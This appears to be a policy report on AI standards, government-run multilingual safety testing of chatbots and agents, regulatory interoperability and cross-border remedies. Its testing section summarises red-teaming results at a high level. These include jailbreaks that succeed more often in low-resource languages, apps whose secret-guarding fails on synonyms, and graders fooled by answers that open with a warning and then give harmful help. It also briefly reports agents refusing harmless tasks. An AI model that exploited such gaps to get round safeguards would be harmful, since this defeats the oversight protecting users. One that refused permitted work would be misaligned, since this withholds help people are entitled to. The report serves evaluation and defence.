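Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate this work and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for. The European Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In its reply to the complaint, the Commission said that it monitors the drafting, sends officials as observers and checks each finished standard against the Act before giving it legal effect. Most of these safeguards come after the drafters have decided what to measure, and if a standard meets the legal requirements, the Commission cannot change its technical content.

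#### Why translate rights at all?

Defenders of standards reply that companies tend to neglect whatever nobody checks. A project manager with a fixed budget will pay for a test the product must pass before it can be sold, but will only mention "respect for dignity" in the annual report. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work and contributed to the quality management standard, similarly values the standard for turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

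This is a good argument for writing requirements, but it doesn't justify leaving out harms that are hard to measure. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to record and track important risks even when no measurement exists yet. The ministry can't easily measure whether claimants feel humiliated, for example, but it can record complaints, interview families and name an official who must respond.

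Dobbe doesn't reject requirements either, but wants engineers to derive them from the needs of the whole system. The seven steps fit this approach because they start with the right and the people, and cover the software only from the third step. A committee that starts with the available metrics and looks for a right to attach to each is much more likely to prove the critics correct.

### What courts and regulators must decide

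Testing can show how often the ministry wrongly refuses families and which groups those errors affect, but not whether the ministry should read mobile-money records at all. That question requires the proportionality test, which an independent court or regulator must be able to apply.

As with the cameras at the bus station, a public authority should set the limits, because a supplier has an interest in generous ones. The authority should also choose the fairness rule, after hearing from the people affected. Regulators need the power to see the test data, order a new test and suspend the software, because otherwise they have to trust whoever paid for the first test.

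Appeal bodies and courts must continue to decide individual cases, since the ministry could meet its 2% limit and still wrongly refuse up to 140 qualifying families a month. In a 2016 case about crushed stone used in an Irish building, the EU's highest court ruled that the legal presumption attached to a European standard did not determine whether the stone was fit for its purpose under national sales law. Similarly, a certificate for welfare software should not determine the outcome of a family's appeal.

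## Testing AI systems in the languages and conditions where they are used

The welfare ministry could check how its software worked for its own claimants, but a government that buys a chatbot or a general-purpose model often has only the developer's test results, mostly from English prompts. Those results can be a poor guide to how the system behaves in Kiswahili on a cheap phone.

### Why a safety result may not hold elsewhere

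Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training tends to work less well in languages with little text to learn from. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, reports that an AI app guarding secret information sometimes failed, in certain languages, to treat different names for the secret (such as "secret phrase" and "special words") as synonyms. People could therefore find it easier to get round the app's protections in those languages. Translated tests tend to use formal language, while people type slang, abbreviations and sentences that mix two languages.

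Local law can change which answers are acceptable. One prompt in an international test depended on *The Waste Land* still being under copyright. The poem is protected in Britain until the end of 2035, but T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a Canadian grader had no violation to look for.

The device people use also affects how safe a chatbot is. Where connections are poor, a health chatbot may work by text message. A single message holds 160 characters in Latin script but only 70 in Telugu or Amharic script, so a warning at the end of a long answer may arrive separately or not at all. On a phone that a family shares, a husband may find his wife's questions about violence at home, which could put her in danger even if the chatbot's advice is excellent. The two large joint tests by governments covered neither text messaging nor shared phones.

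People also abuse AI differently in different places. A fraud test built around credit cards would miss scams in which criminals impersonate mobile-money agents. Before an earlier Singaporean exercise, participants from nine countries identified the three most worrying kinds of bias in each country, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. Outsiders would probably have missed some of these biases.

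### How governments run a joint test

Most of the joint testing by governments has come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates the network. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None is in Latin America, South Asia or the Arab world.

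All the members except the United States took part in the network's second joint test, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe. Singapore led the work, which had six steps:

1. **Choosing harms.** The institutes chose privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions.
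2. **Choosing prompts.** They took 699 prompts from three existing datasets, including 251 jailbreaking attempts.
3. **Translation.** People and translation software put the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked them. This produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, although some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi, received only part of the set.
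4. **Running the models.** Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both from 2024, in English and the nine other languages. Japan and Australia repeated the test in Japanese and Mandarin.
5. **Grading.** A third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Native speakers then graded the responses, and their verdict prevailed.
6. **Comparison.** The institutes compared languages, kinds of harm, and human and automated grades.

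Translating the prompts made the test quick to extend but left foreign content in them. One of the three datasets was originally Japanese, so one Telugu prompt asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough and testers should adapt prompts to each culture.

The *Samiksha* project in India, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, tests AI systems with locally written questions. The team first interviewed 14 civil society organisations about health, law, education and finance. Paid native speakers then wrote more than 23,000 questions in ten Indian languages and English. One questioner wants to change gynaecologists because hers tells her mother everything, a problem that would not have come up in a translated American medical exam. The project measures the quality of answers more than resistance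 to misuse, but testers could write safety prompts in the same way. However, results are harder to compare across languages when each language has different questions.

### What the second test found

On average, graders accepted 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15 points. The gaps were larger for jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts. Among the jailbreaking prompts where the content of the Korean and English responses differed, 98 attacks succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

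Some responses rated acceptable were useless. For one model, more than three-quarters of the responses to Telugu prompts were in English. Graders sometimes marked nonsense as harmless because it contained nothing dangerous. A model with a better command of the language might give a dangerous answer to the same prompt, so a high safety score in a language the model handles poorly is not reassuring.

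#### Errors by the automated judge

The automated judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Japan's institute published the details for 400 responses from each model.

| Japanese responses | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, accepted by the automated judge | 40 | 19 |
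| Share acceptable according to people | 80% | 93% |
| Share acceptable according to the judge | 90% | 97% |

The judge missed more than half of the unacceptable responses. These errors raised the first model's score by ten points, about as much as the largest gaps between languages. The judge's most common error across the languages was to accept responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Kiswahili, it failed to recognise a response beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

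Human grades have weaknesses too. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may partly explain why they never overruled a verdict of unacceptable. One person graded all the Farsi responses, and another graded all the Telugu ones. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and judged responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so a government in another Cantonese-speaking area would need to grade the responses again.

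### Testing agents

The network's third joint test covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and the rest came from public benchmarks.

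The two models passed an average of 46% and 23% of the tasks. These rates are lower than those for chat, but they don't measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing harmless work or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Translators caused some failures by changing a name in the task but not in the matching tool. Only one of the models did better in English than in other languages.

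Automated judges were less reliable in this test than in the chat test. Depending on the language, one judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The differences were largest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Human graders are therefore most needed in these three languages, which also have the fewest trained graders.

### Tests and research in 2026

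The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, for independent evaluators. UK AISI lists the guide and several discussion papers from the meeting, but no new joint test. The United States remains a member. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote in February that its AI centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

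Smaller groups have continued testing. Singapore and South Korea gave agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent could finish a task correctly and still mishandle private data, according to Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI). Participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries also tried to extract data from AI apps in English and regional languages. Singapore AISI (2026) reports that the apps' security was inconsistent and their protection across languages was inadequate.

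*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, warns that safety training can be less effective in languages with little training text and in prompts that mix languages. However, one of its examples is the network's test of two 2024 models, which doesn't measure the gap in the models people use now. Public benchmarks don't help much in measuring it because most concentrate on widely used languages, according to *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025).

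Older models had large safety gaps between languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of a set of harmful requests by trying several less widely used languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, compared with under 1% in English. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) found that automated and human graders agreed less when they scored individual answers than when they compared two answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. In Singapore's late-2024 exercise, nearly 70% of the bias incidents were in regional languages (Campaign Asia, *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*). That share also depends on how many prompts participants tried in each language. Developers have improved their models since then, so a negotiator who quotes these numbers as current will be easy to rebut.

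### How many prompts a country needs

A ministry that wants its own figures must first decide how small a gap it needs to detect. Suppose a model responds safely to 95% of risky prompts in English, and the ministry wants to know whether it does worse in Hausa. If *p*₁ is the safe share in English and *p*₂ the safe share in Hausa, the number of prompts needed in each language is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

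The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For a fall from 95% to 85%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 140

The table also shows the estimated grading time if the ministry wants a separate result for each of five harms and two people each spend three minutes grading every Hausa response.

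| Fall in safe responses | Prompts per language for each harm | Hours for each grader, five harms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 | 35 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 108 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,055 | 264 |

Two graders could therefore test one model in one language for a ten-point fall in a week, but testing for a three-point fall would take them more than six weeks. The smaller fall still matters, because it would mean 3,000 more unsafe responses a month for a service that receives 100,000 risky requests in that time.

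By this formula, the network's tests could reliably detect only large gaps. Three of the five harms in the second test had 100 prompts each, enough to detect a drop from 95% to about 83%. With 156 agent tasks and a pass rate of around 40%, a language's pass rate would have to be about 15 points lower for the test to detect the gap. Seah and colleagues call their sample small and put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

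A country with few annotators should probably test one or two serious harms properly rather than five badly. In one of the Seoul papers, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first which decision the result will inform, and then start with a light test. If the ministry finds no significant gap with 140 prompts, it should report that it would probably have noticed a ten-point fall, not that the model is equally safe in Hausa. Using the same prompts in both languages can reduce the number needed if the model tends to fail on the same ones.

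Automated grading saves less work than it seems to. In the Japanese example, the judge accepted 359 of the first model's 400 responses, and people would have had to read all 359 to find every one of the 40 it wrongly accepted. But a random sample of 100 of the accepted responses would have contained about 11 unacceptable ones, which is enough to show that the judge's score was much too high. A small team could let a model grade everything, check a random sample of what it accepts, and correct the total.

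### Building the capacity to test

A national institute can sign agreements with developers, hold confidential results and apply to join the network. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's government on evaluating the company's models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). But an institute needs permanent staff, and a poor country with dozens of languages can't employ graders for all of them.

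Countries could share the cost of testing through a regional institute. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could use one set of Kiswahili prompts, with a reviewer in each country adapting the questions on law and fraud. Members would need to agree in advance that the institute may publish results without their approval. Otherwise, a government could suppress a test of its own police software.

University partnerships are probably the quickest way to start, because universities already have linguists and native-speaking students. Even Australia, a rich country, used outside researchers for the second joint test. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) credits experts from Data61, part of the national science agency. But research grants end, and developers are less likely to show an unreleased model to a university.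 A sensible first step might be a university team that contributes to a regional collection of prompts, with one ministry official who can sign agreements on the team's behalf.

Early access to models depends on foreign governments as well as companies. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, then reversed the request, according to an October report in the Telegraph cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the US government can interrupt Britain's access, a smaller country shouldn't build its testing programme around early access. It can test released models through an ordinary paid account, and downloadable ones without needing permission. Computing power is a smaller obstacle for such testing than for training a model, since a few thousand short answers from a commercial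 model would probably cost less than paying people to grade them.

### Who owns the test data and who gets paid

Publishing test prompts lets other countries reuse them, but developers can also train on them, after which a good score proves little. The network put the second test's datasets in a public toolkit. Slides from a talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, advise against releasing a benchmark if important decisions will depend on it. A ministry could publish a tenth of its prompts as examples and keep the rest private at a local university or statistics office.

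The parties should agree in the contract who will own the test prompts before anyone writes them. If a foreign company pays for the work and the contract gives it all the rights, the ministry may later have to buy back prompts that its own citizens wrote. A fairer contract would leave the rights with a local institution, let the company use the results, and forbid training on the prompts without a separate agreement. Prompt writers should also know who will use their work, especially if they draw on their own illnesses or debts.

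Karya, the Indian company that recruited the Samiksha workers, pays well above the minimum wage, according to the company and its partners. Safety graders need decent pay at least as much as those workers do, since they may spend weeks reading about violence and abuse. They should also have counselling and the right to skip material. The largest test in the table takes 528 hours to grade. This would cost $1,056 at $2 an hour, roughly what the Kenyan contractor's data workers earned, and about $3,200 more at $8 an hour, for a total of $4,224.

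## Connecting national frameworks

When a health ministry pays to test a chatbot in Hausa, neighbouring countries save money only if their regulators accept the result. Governments can connect their frameworks in at least seven ways, which the table lists from loosest to tightest. Tighter connections save companies more work but make it harder for a country to insist on a protection that its partners lack.

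| Method | What it needs | What it saves | Who adapts | How people can lose protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Agreed definitions | Misunderstandings | Whoever gives up its own terms | The definition leaves out a harmful system |
| Crosswalk | Experts who compare two texts line by line | Research by companies | Nobody, formally | Readers take similar topics for equal duties |
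| Common reporting format | Agreed questions and units | Repeated paperwork | Countries that didn't design the form | The form has no space for some harms |
| Common standard | One text and qualified auditors | Repeated audits | Countries that joined the drafting late | The certificate covers less than buyers assume |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Confidence in foreign laboratories | A second test | Laboratories, or the importing country | The test ignores local conditions |
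| Equivalence decision | A finding that foreign rules achieve the same result | Compliance with a second set of rules | Usually the smaller market | Officials accept weaker rules to help trade |
| Harmonised law | Legislatures that will pass the same text | Most duplication | Every member | Members can't adopt stricter rules |

### Shared vocabulary

Japan and the United States matched the terms in their AI guidelines in April 2024 and the concepts in September, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. The most influential shared definition is the OECD's 2023 definition of "AI system", which the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention use with small changes.

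How a law defines AI can decide whom it protects. The EU AI Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules that people wrote. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people, would probably have fallen outside such a definition, because it calculated welfare debts by averaging a person's annual income over the year. Countries can share a definition of AI for testing and reporting and still let people contest any automated decision, whether or not the system that made it counts as AI.

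### Crosswalks

In October 2023 Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. It was the first joint mapping either government had completed with another, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*.

FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* notes that one AI Verify check can correspond to several NIST categories. AI Verify's technical tests have no NIST counterpart because NIST's framework has no testing toolkit. AI Verify also sets no pass mark. Where the two frameworks match, a company can therefore use the same work for both, but they may not be equally strict.

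A second crosswalk, IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), covers generative AI. It matches each of 212 NIST actions to at least one AI Verify check, but it leaves out any AI Verify check that has no NIST counterpart. None of the 212 rows cites AI Verify's principle on repeatable results, and only one cites its principle on human agency and oversight. A regulator in Singapore who wanted to know what an American company following NIST might have skipped would need a table that lists every AI Verify check and shows which ones NIST covers.

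INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) matches NIST's guidance to the ISO standard's clause on setting up communication and consultation, but not to its clause on communication and consultation during risk management. A company could satisfy the matched clause with a written procedure without speaking to the people its system affects.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes how analysts can record whether one requirement is equal to another, narrower, broader or merely overlapping, which is more informative than a bare list of matches. A government can also influence the result by writing the crosswalk itself and starting from its own requirements. NIST accepts outside submissions by email, but the only foreign contributors it lists are from Singapore, South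 Korea and Japan.

#### A worked example

Suppose Framework A, from a large exporting country, has 40 requirements and Framework B, from a smaller importing country, has 25. Experts find that 20 of the requirements in B match requirements in A.

| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 40 | 25 |
| Matched | 20 (50%) | 20 (80%) |
| Unmatched | 20 | 5 |

B's list covers half of A's, while A's covers 80% of B's. A trade official could truthfully tell B's government that products certified under A already meet 80% of its rules. But the percentage gives a rule on file formats the same weight as a right of appeal. Suppose B's five unmatched requirements are all rights protections:

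- telling people that AI shaped a decision about them
- testing in the country's official languages
- consulting affected groups before deployment
- human review of contested decisions
- compensation for proven harm

If the two governments base recognition on the 20 shared requirements, a system certified under A can enter B's market without B's five additional protections. B's own developers must still meet all 25 requirements, so they pay for protections that their foreign competitors can skip. They will probably lobby to abolish those five.

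B can prevent this by attaching a list of non-negotiable requirements to the agreement. It would accept A's certificate as proof of the 20 shared items, but let the product in only after the developer had shown that it met the other five. If checking each requirement costs $2,000, the options for a developer from A compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Extra cost of entering B's market | Rights protections met |
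|---|---|---|
| No recognition | $50,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Recognition of the 20 shared items only | $0 | 0 of 5 |
| Recognition plus the non-negotiable list | $10,000 | 5 of 5 |

The list keeps 80% of the saving and all five protections. A developer from B that wants to sell in A's market could face 20 extra checks, at $40,000, so B's negotiators should ask which of those A needs.

The list may also have to include some matched requirements. If four of the 20 matches were only partial, for example because A tests accuracy only in English, A's full coverage of B would fall from 80% to 64%. The agreement should also let B stop accepting a certificate for any requirement that A later weakens or repeals. In return, B should keep the list short and apply it to its own developers. Otherwise, trading partners will reasonably suspect protectionism.

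### Common reporting formats and the proposal for ISO-like protocols

Under the G7's reporting framework, companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose a standard file that would accompany an AI system and that regulators' software could read. They compare it to a nutrition label. The file would identify the system and its intended use, and report where its data came from, how well it performs, how it treats different groups and how much energy it uses. Each country would still set its own legal limits.

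Their main example is software that ranks job applicants. Among age groups, the lowest selection rate is 0.82 times the highest, just above the 0.80 threshold in the file. A regulator whose law required 0.90 could reject the product without ordering a new test. But for gender, the file contains only a difference in equal opportunity, so a regulator could not find the selection rates for women there. As with the loan software, including the counts for each group would solve this.

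The example also lists Bangladesh as a place of use, although all 50,000 test cases are from the EU. The format would at least let a regulator in Dhaka see this immediately. But the file has no field for complaints, appeals or compensation, and the only contact it lists is the developer's compliance office.

#### The GDPR as a precedent

Wasi and colleagues rely heavily on experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They argue that the law set requirements for companies, which could learn how to meet them from ISO 27001, an international standard on information security. They also credit "privacy by design", which means building safeguards into a system from the start and which the GDPR made a legal duty.

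This history is a good argument for combining laws with standards, but it doesn't show that the standard made the law succeed. Companies could have adopted ISO 27001 from 2005, but regulators couldn't fine them up to 4% of their worldwide turnover until the GDPR took effect in 2018. A certified company can also securely store data that it had no right to collect. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also limited because ISO 27001 covers how an organisation works, while their file has to describe a product whose behaviour may change with new data or unexpected prompts.

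#### Verification and adoption

A developer would sign the file digitally. The signature proves that nobody has altered the figures since, but not that the developer tested the system honestly. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to repeat the tests, and regulators to withdraw certificates when a system's later performance differs from the certified results.

They expect the format to spread through purchasing, as lists of software components did after the US government began requiring them from suppliers. Large public buyers, such as the US Defense Department, would demand the file within one or two years, and the main cloud companies would settle on a common version in about three. Smaller countries and regional blocs would then adopt it to avoid designing their own. ISO might approve it after four or five years.

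The proposal also calls for the Global South to help manage the format, but on this timetable the large buyers and cloud companies would already have chosen its fields. Countries with less buying power could act earlier, because the design allows additional modules. For example, health ministries that share a contract clause on language testing could turn it into a module and add a field for complaints.

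### Common standards

With a common standard, a company can use one audit for customers in several countries. Singapore has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 nationally and set up an accreditation programme for it, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. Accreditation means an official body checks the auditors. Companies in a country without accredited auditors have to hire them from abroad, which can make certification too expensive for small companies.

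An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a particular product, such as a diagnostic tool, is safe. Faveri and colleagues suggest pairing it with a second certificate for the product itself.

### Mutual recognition of tests

Faveri and colleagues, who finished their research in October 2025, found no mutual recognition agreements between AI frameworks. The EU AI Act does allow a testing body in another country to assess products for the European market if that country has such an agreement with the EU.

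Negotiators need to settle which country's rules a testing laboratory will apply. Under most existing agreements on goods such as telecoms equipment, a laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules. The manufacturer saves time and shipping costs, and the importing country keeps its protections. Under looser agreements, the importing country accepts products that meet the exporting country's rules, and loses any protections those rules lack.

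Even the stricter kind of agreement depends on trust between regulators. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's assessments in six sectors. The telecoms part worked, but the medical devices part never came fully into operation. For AI, recognition should cover particular tests and languages rather than everything a laboratory does, since a laboratory that tests security well may have nobody who can grade answers in Amharic.

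### Equivalence decisions

In an equivalence decision, a government accepts compliance with foreign rules because it judges that they achieve the same result as its own. Faveri and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or a safety agreement with the US federal government, as a way of complying with state rules. This would have saved developers a second set of procedures. But the EU code lists only four severe risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a state accepted the code in place of a rule against discrimination, the people that rule protected would be worse off.

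#### How the EU exports its data protection rules

Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely to another country if the European Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. The EU's highest court has interpreted this to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The Commission examines the country's laws, whether its regulator is independent, and whether people can enforce their rights in court. Without such a decision, companies usually have to rely on special contracts and legal assessments, which gives governments a strong reason to adopt similar laws.

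Argentina obtained an EU adequacy decision on data protection in 2003, and Uruguay obtained one in 2012. Japan obtained one in 2019 after it adopted supplementary rules for data from the EU, which gave Europeans' data in Japan some protections that Japanese people's data did not have. The EU's court struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and again in 2020 after finding that American law did not protect Europeans well enough from surveillance.

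The EU's adequacy decisions show that an equivalence test can include remedies and independent oversight, and that a court can enforce it even against a powerful partner. But the EU writes the test and decides who passes, and it considers commercial ties when choosing which countries to assess. By the end of 2025, no African country had received an adequacy decision, although most had data protection laws.

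A group of countries with a large enough market could set a similar test for AI, based on the rights minimum. Brazil's data protection law already lets its regulator assess other countries. In September 2025 the Commission proposed a decision on Brazil while Brazil prepared one on the EU, so each side had to satisfy the other.

### Harmonised law

The EU AI Act replaces what could have been 27 national laws. Small member states had votes on the text and can use a common court, which makes adapting to the Act more acceptable to them. Few other regions have such institutions.

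The EU AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, but it lets them protect workers better and limit remote biometric identification more strictly. Countries elsewhere that harmonise their laws could let any member exceed the minimum rights protections. A delay to the shared rules would still affect every member, as it did across all 27 EU countries when the Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed.

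### Lessons from four older technologies

Faveri and colleagues studied earlier attempts at interoperability in nanomaterials, European spatial data, telecommunications and the internet. They draw four lessons: keep frameworks adaptable, agree early on definitions and measurements, build in verification, and bring engineers and regulators together.

#### Nanomaterials

In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Nobody had yet validated a standard way of counting them, so laboratories classified identical materials differently. An EU project called NanoDefine, with 29 partners in 11 countries, compared more than 40 methods, wrote 23 standard procedures and built a software tool to help users choose among them. The Commission cited the project when it revised the definition in 2022.

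This lesson applies well to frameworks that measure fairness differently. However, unlike a particle's size, a chatbot's error rate may differ between Lagos and Berlin, so AI regulators also need to specify where and on whom to test.

#### European spatial data

A 2007 EU law, the INSPIRE Directive, required governments to share maps and environmental data in common formats. Only Belgium met the 2009 deadline for putting it into national law. By 2023, more than 95% of the required datasets were available online, which helped countries along the Rhine model floods together. But 35% of the datasets on rivers and lakes were out of date. Spain spent €48 million converting land records to a format that then worked badly with modern cloud systems. Greece and Italy ran separate systems for domestic and EU use.

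The lesson for AI is not to write file formats into law or count published documents as success. Faveri and colleagues found that jointly funded projects, such as one among the Baltic countries, achieved more lasting results than legal pressure alone, which suggests that poorer countries will need money as well as deadlines.

#### Telecommunications

Twenty states agreed on telegraph standards in Paris in 1865. Adoption was voluntary, which reassured governments worried about their sovereignty. But when war broke out in 1914, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and it later intercepted a secret German telegram sent over cables under British control. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, companies and governments moved towards "zero trust" networks, which repeatedly check the identity of users and devices.

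Governments that recognise each other's AI tests should also plan for a loss of trust. Each should be able to repeat a test without the other's permission and suspend a certificate quickly.

#### Internet protocols

The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, competed in the 1980s with a more formal model from ISO. Faveri and colleagues attribute the success of TCP/IP partly to its engineers' habit of adopting whatever worked and partly to the US government's use of the protocols in its own networks. They cite the historian Andrew Russell, who argues that ISO's openness was a fatal flaw because it let participants delay the work.

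Russell's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who wants more countries to take part, but its TCP/IP example is more relevant to file formats than to rights. TCP/IP only had to move data between computers, whatever the data contained, so a small group could settle the technical questions without deciding whose values should apply. People writing rules on hiring or welfare software have to make that decision.

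Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that all four cases come from Europe and North America. The main test of success was whether systems worked together, so INSPIRE could pass it even if nobody living beside a polluted river got cleaner water.

### Leaving some differences in place

Frameworks don't have to match everywhere. T20 Brasil, part of a network of research institutes that advises the G20, argues that regulatory diversity is not inherently harmful. It points out that civil society groups mostly complain about ineffective rights protection, not about differences between countries' rules, and it warns against undermining national rules with weak common standards. It nevertheless recommends that G20 members recognise each other's AI regulations as equivalent, which could undermine national rules in the same way unless the agreements include a list of non-negotiable requirements.

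T20 Brasil thinks harmonisation could benefit multinational companies, while Faveri and colleagues argue that large companies gain from fragmentation because they can afford to comply with many rules. Both can be right. A start-up in Kampala that sells in five countries would save money under common rules, but one that sells only in Uganda might have to pay for an audit designed for multinationals.

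#### Room to experiment

When countries try different rules, others can learn from the results. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, largely let employers decide whether it applied to their software. In 2024 researchers from Cornell University and partner organisations checked 391 employers and found published bias audits from only 18. Because employers had this discretion, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law. Other governments can now avoid this weakness. If every country had copied the law at once, they would all have had to amend it.

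#### Local priorities

Local priorities are a good reason for countries to use different tests and thresholds. A country where many people share phones may need stricter privacy rules for health chatbots, and one with little water may want data centres to report their water use every month. Either country could still accept a foreign security test.

#### Protection against a shared mistake

Aviation authorities around the world relied largely on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator had delegated much of the work to Boeing and missed the danger in a flight control system. After two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people, European and Canadian regulators carried out their own reviews before letting the plane fly again.

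If AI regulators all accept the same test, they all risk missing the same faults. If each test misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time, two independent tests would both miss it only 4% of the time, and three would all miss it 0.8% of the time. The real benefit is smaller, because laboratories often use the same datasets and automated judges and so make the same errors. Independent tests also cost money, so it makes sense for regulators to reserve them for severe harms and accept foreign results for the rest.

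#### Limits to diversity

Differences between national frameworks can also lead to separate blocs. In Digital Watch's workshop transcript *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance* (2024), Sam Daws of Oxford University warned of two closed groups of AI systems, one around BRICS and one around Western countries, with mistrust between them. A shared vocabulary and reporting format would at least let regulators in each bloc read the other's evidence.

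The need for room to experiment is a reason to let countries protect people in different ways, but it doesn't justify dropping a protection from the rights minimum. A government that removes the right to complain, for example, loses one of the best ways to find out that its experiment has failed.

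## Reporting incidents and providing remedies across borders

Connected frameworks let an AI system enter many countries based on tests done in one. If the system then harms someone abroad, most of the evidence and money will probably be in the developer's country.

Suppose a clinic in Malawi uses a health chatbot that a South African company built on an American model. The chatbot gives a mother the wrong dose of a medicine in Chichewa, and her child ends up in hospital. The family's chances of a remedy depend on four things:

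- **Noticing the harm.** A nurse may record a dosing error without knowing that the chatbot caused it. The developer may have the conversation logs but nobody who reads Chichewa.
- **Telling the authorities.** The health ministry will hear about the error only if the clinic reports it, or if a law or contract obliges the companies to.
- **Getting the records.** The ministry can order the clinic to hand over its files, but it has little power over companies in Johannesburg or San Francisco.
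- **Making a claim.** The mother can sue the clinic. To sue the developer, she must persuade a Malawian court that it has authority over a foreign company, or pay a lawyer in California.

### What the reporting rules require

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm involving the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's emergency office |
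| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death, serious damage, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | The authority of the member state where it happened |
| OECD's reporting framework (2025) | Any AI incident | None, since it is voluntary | Whoever adopts the form |

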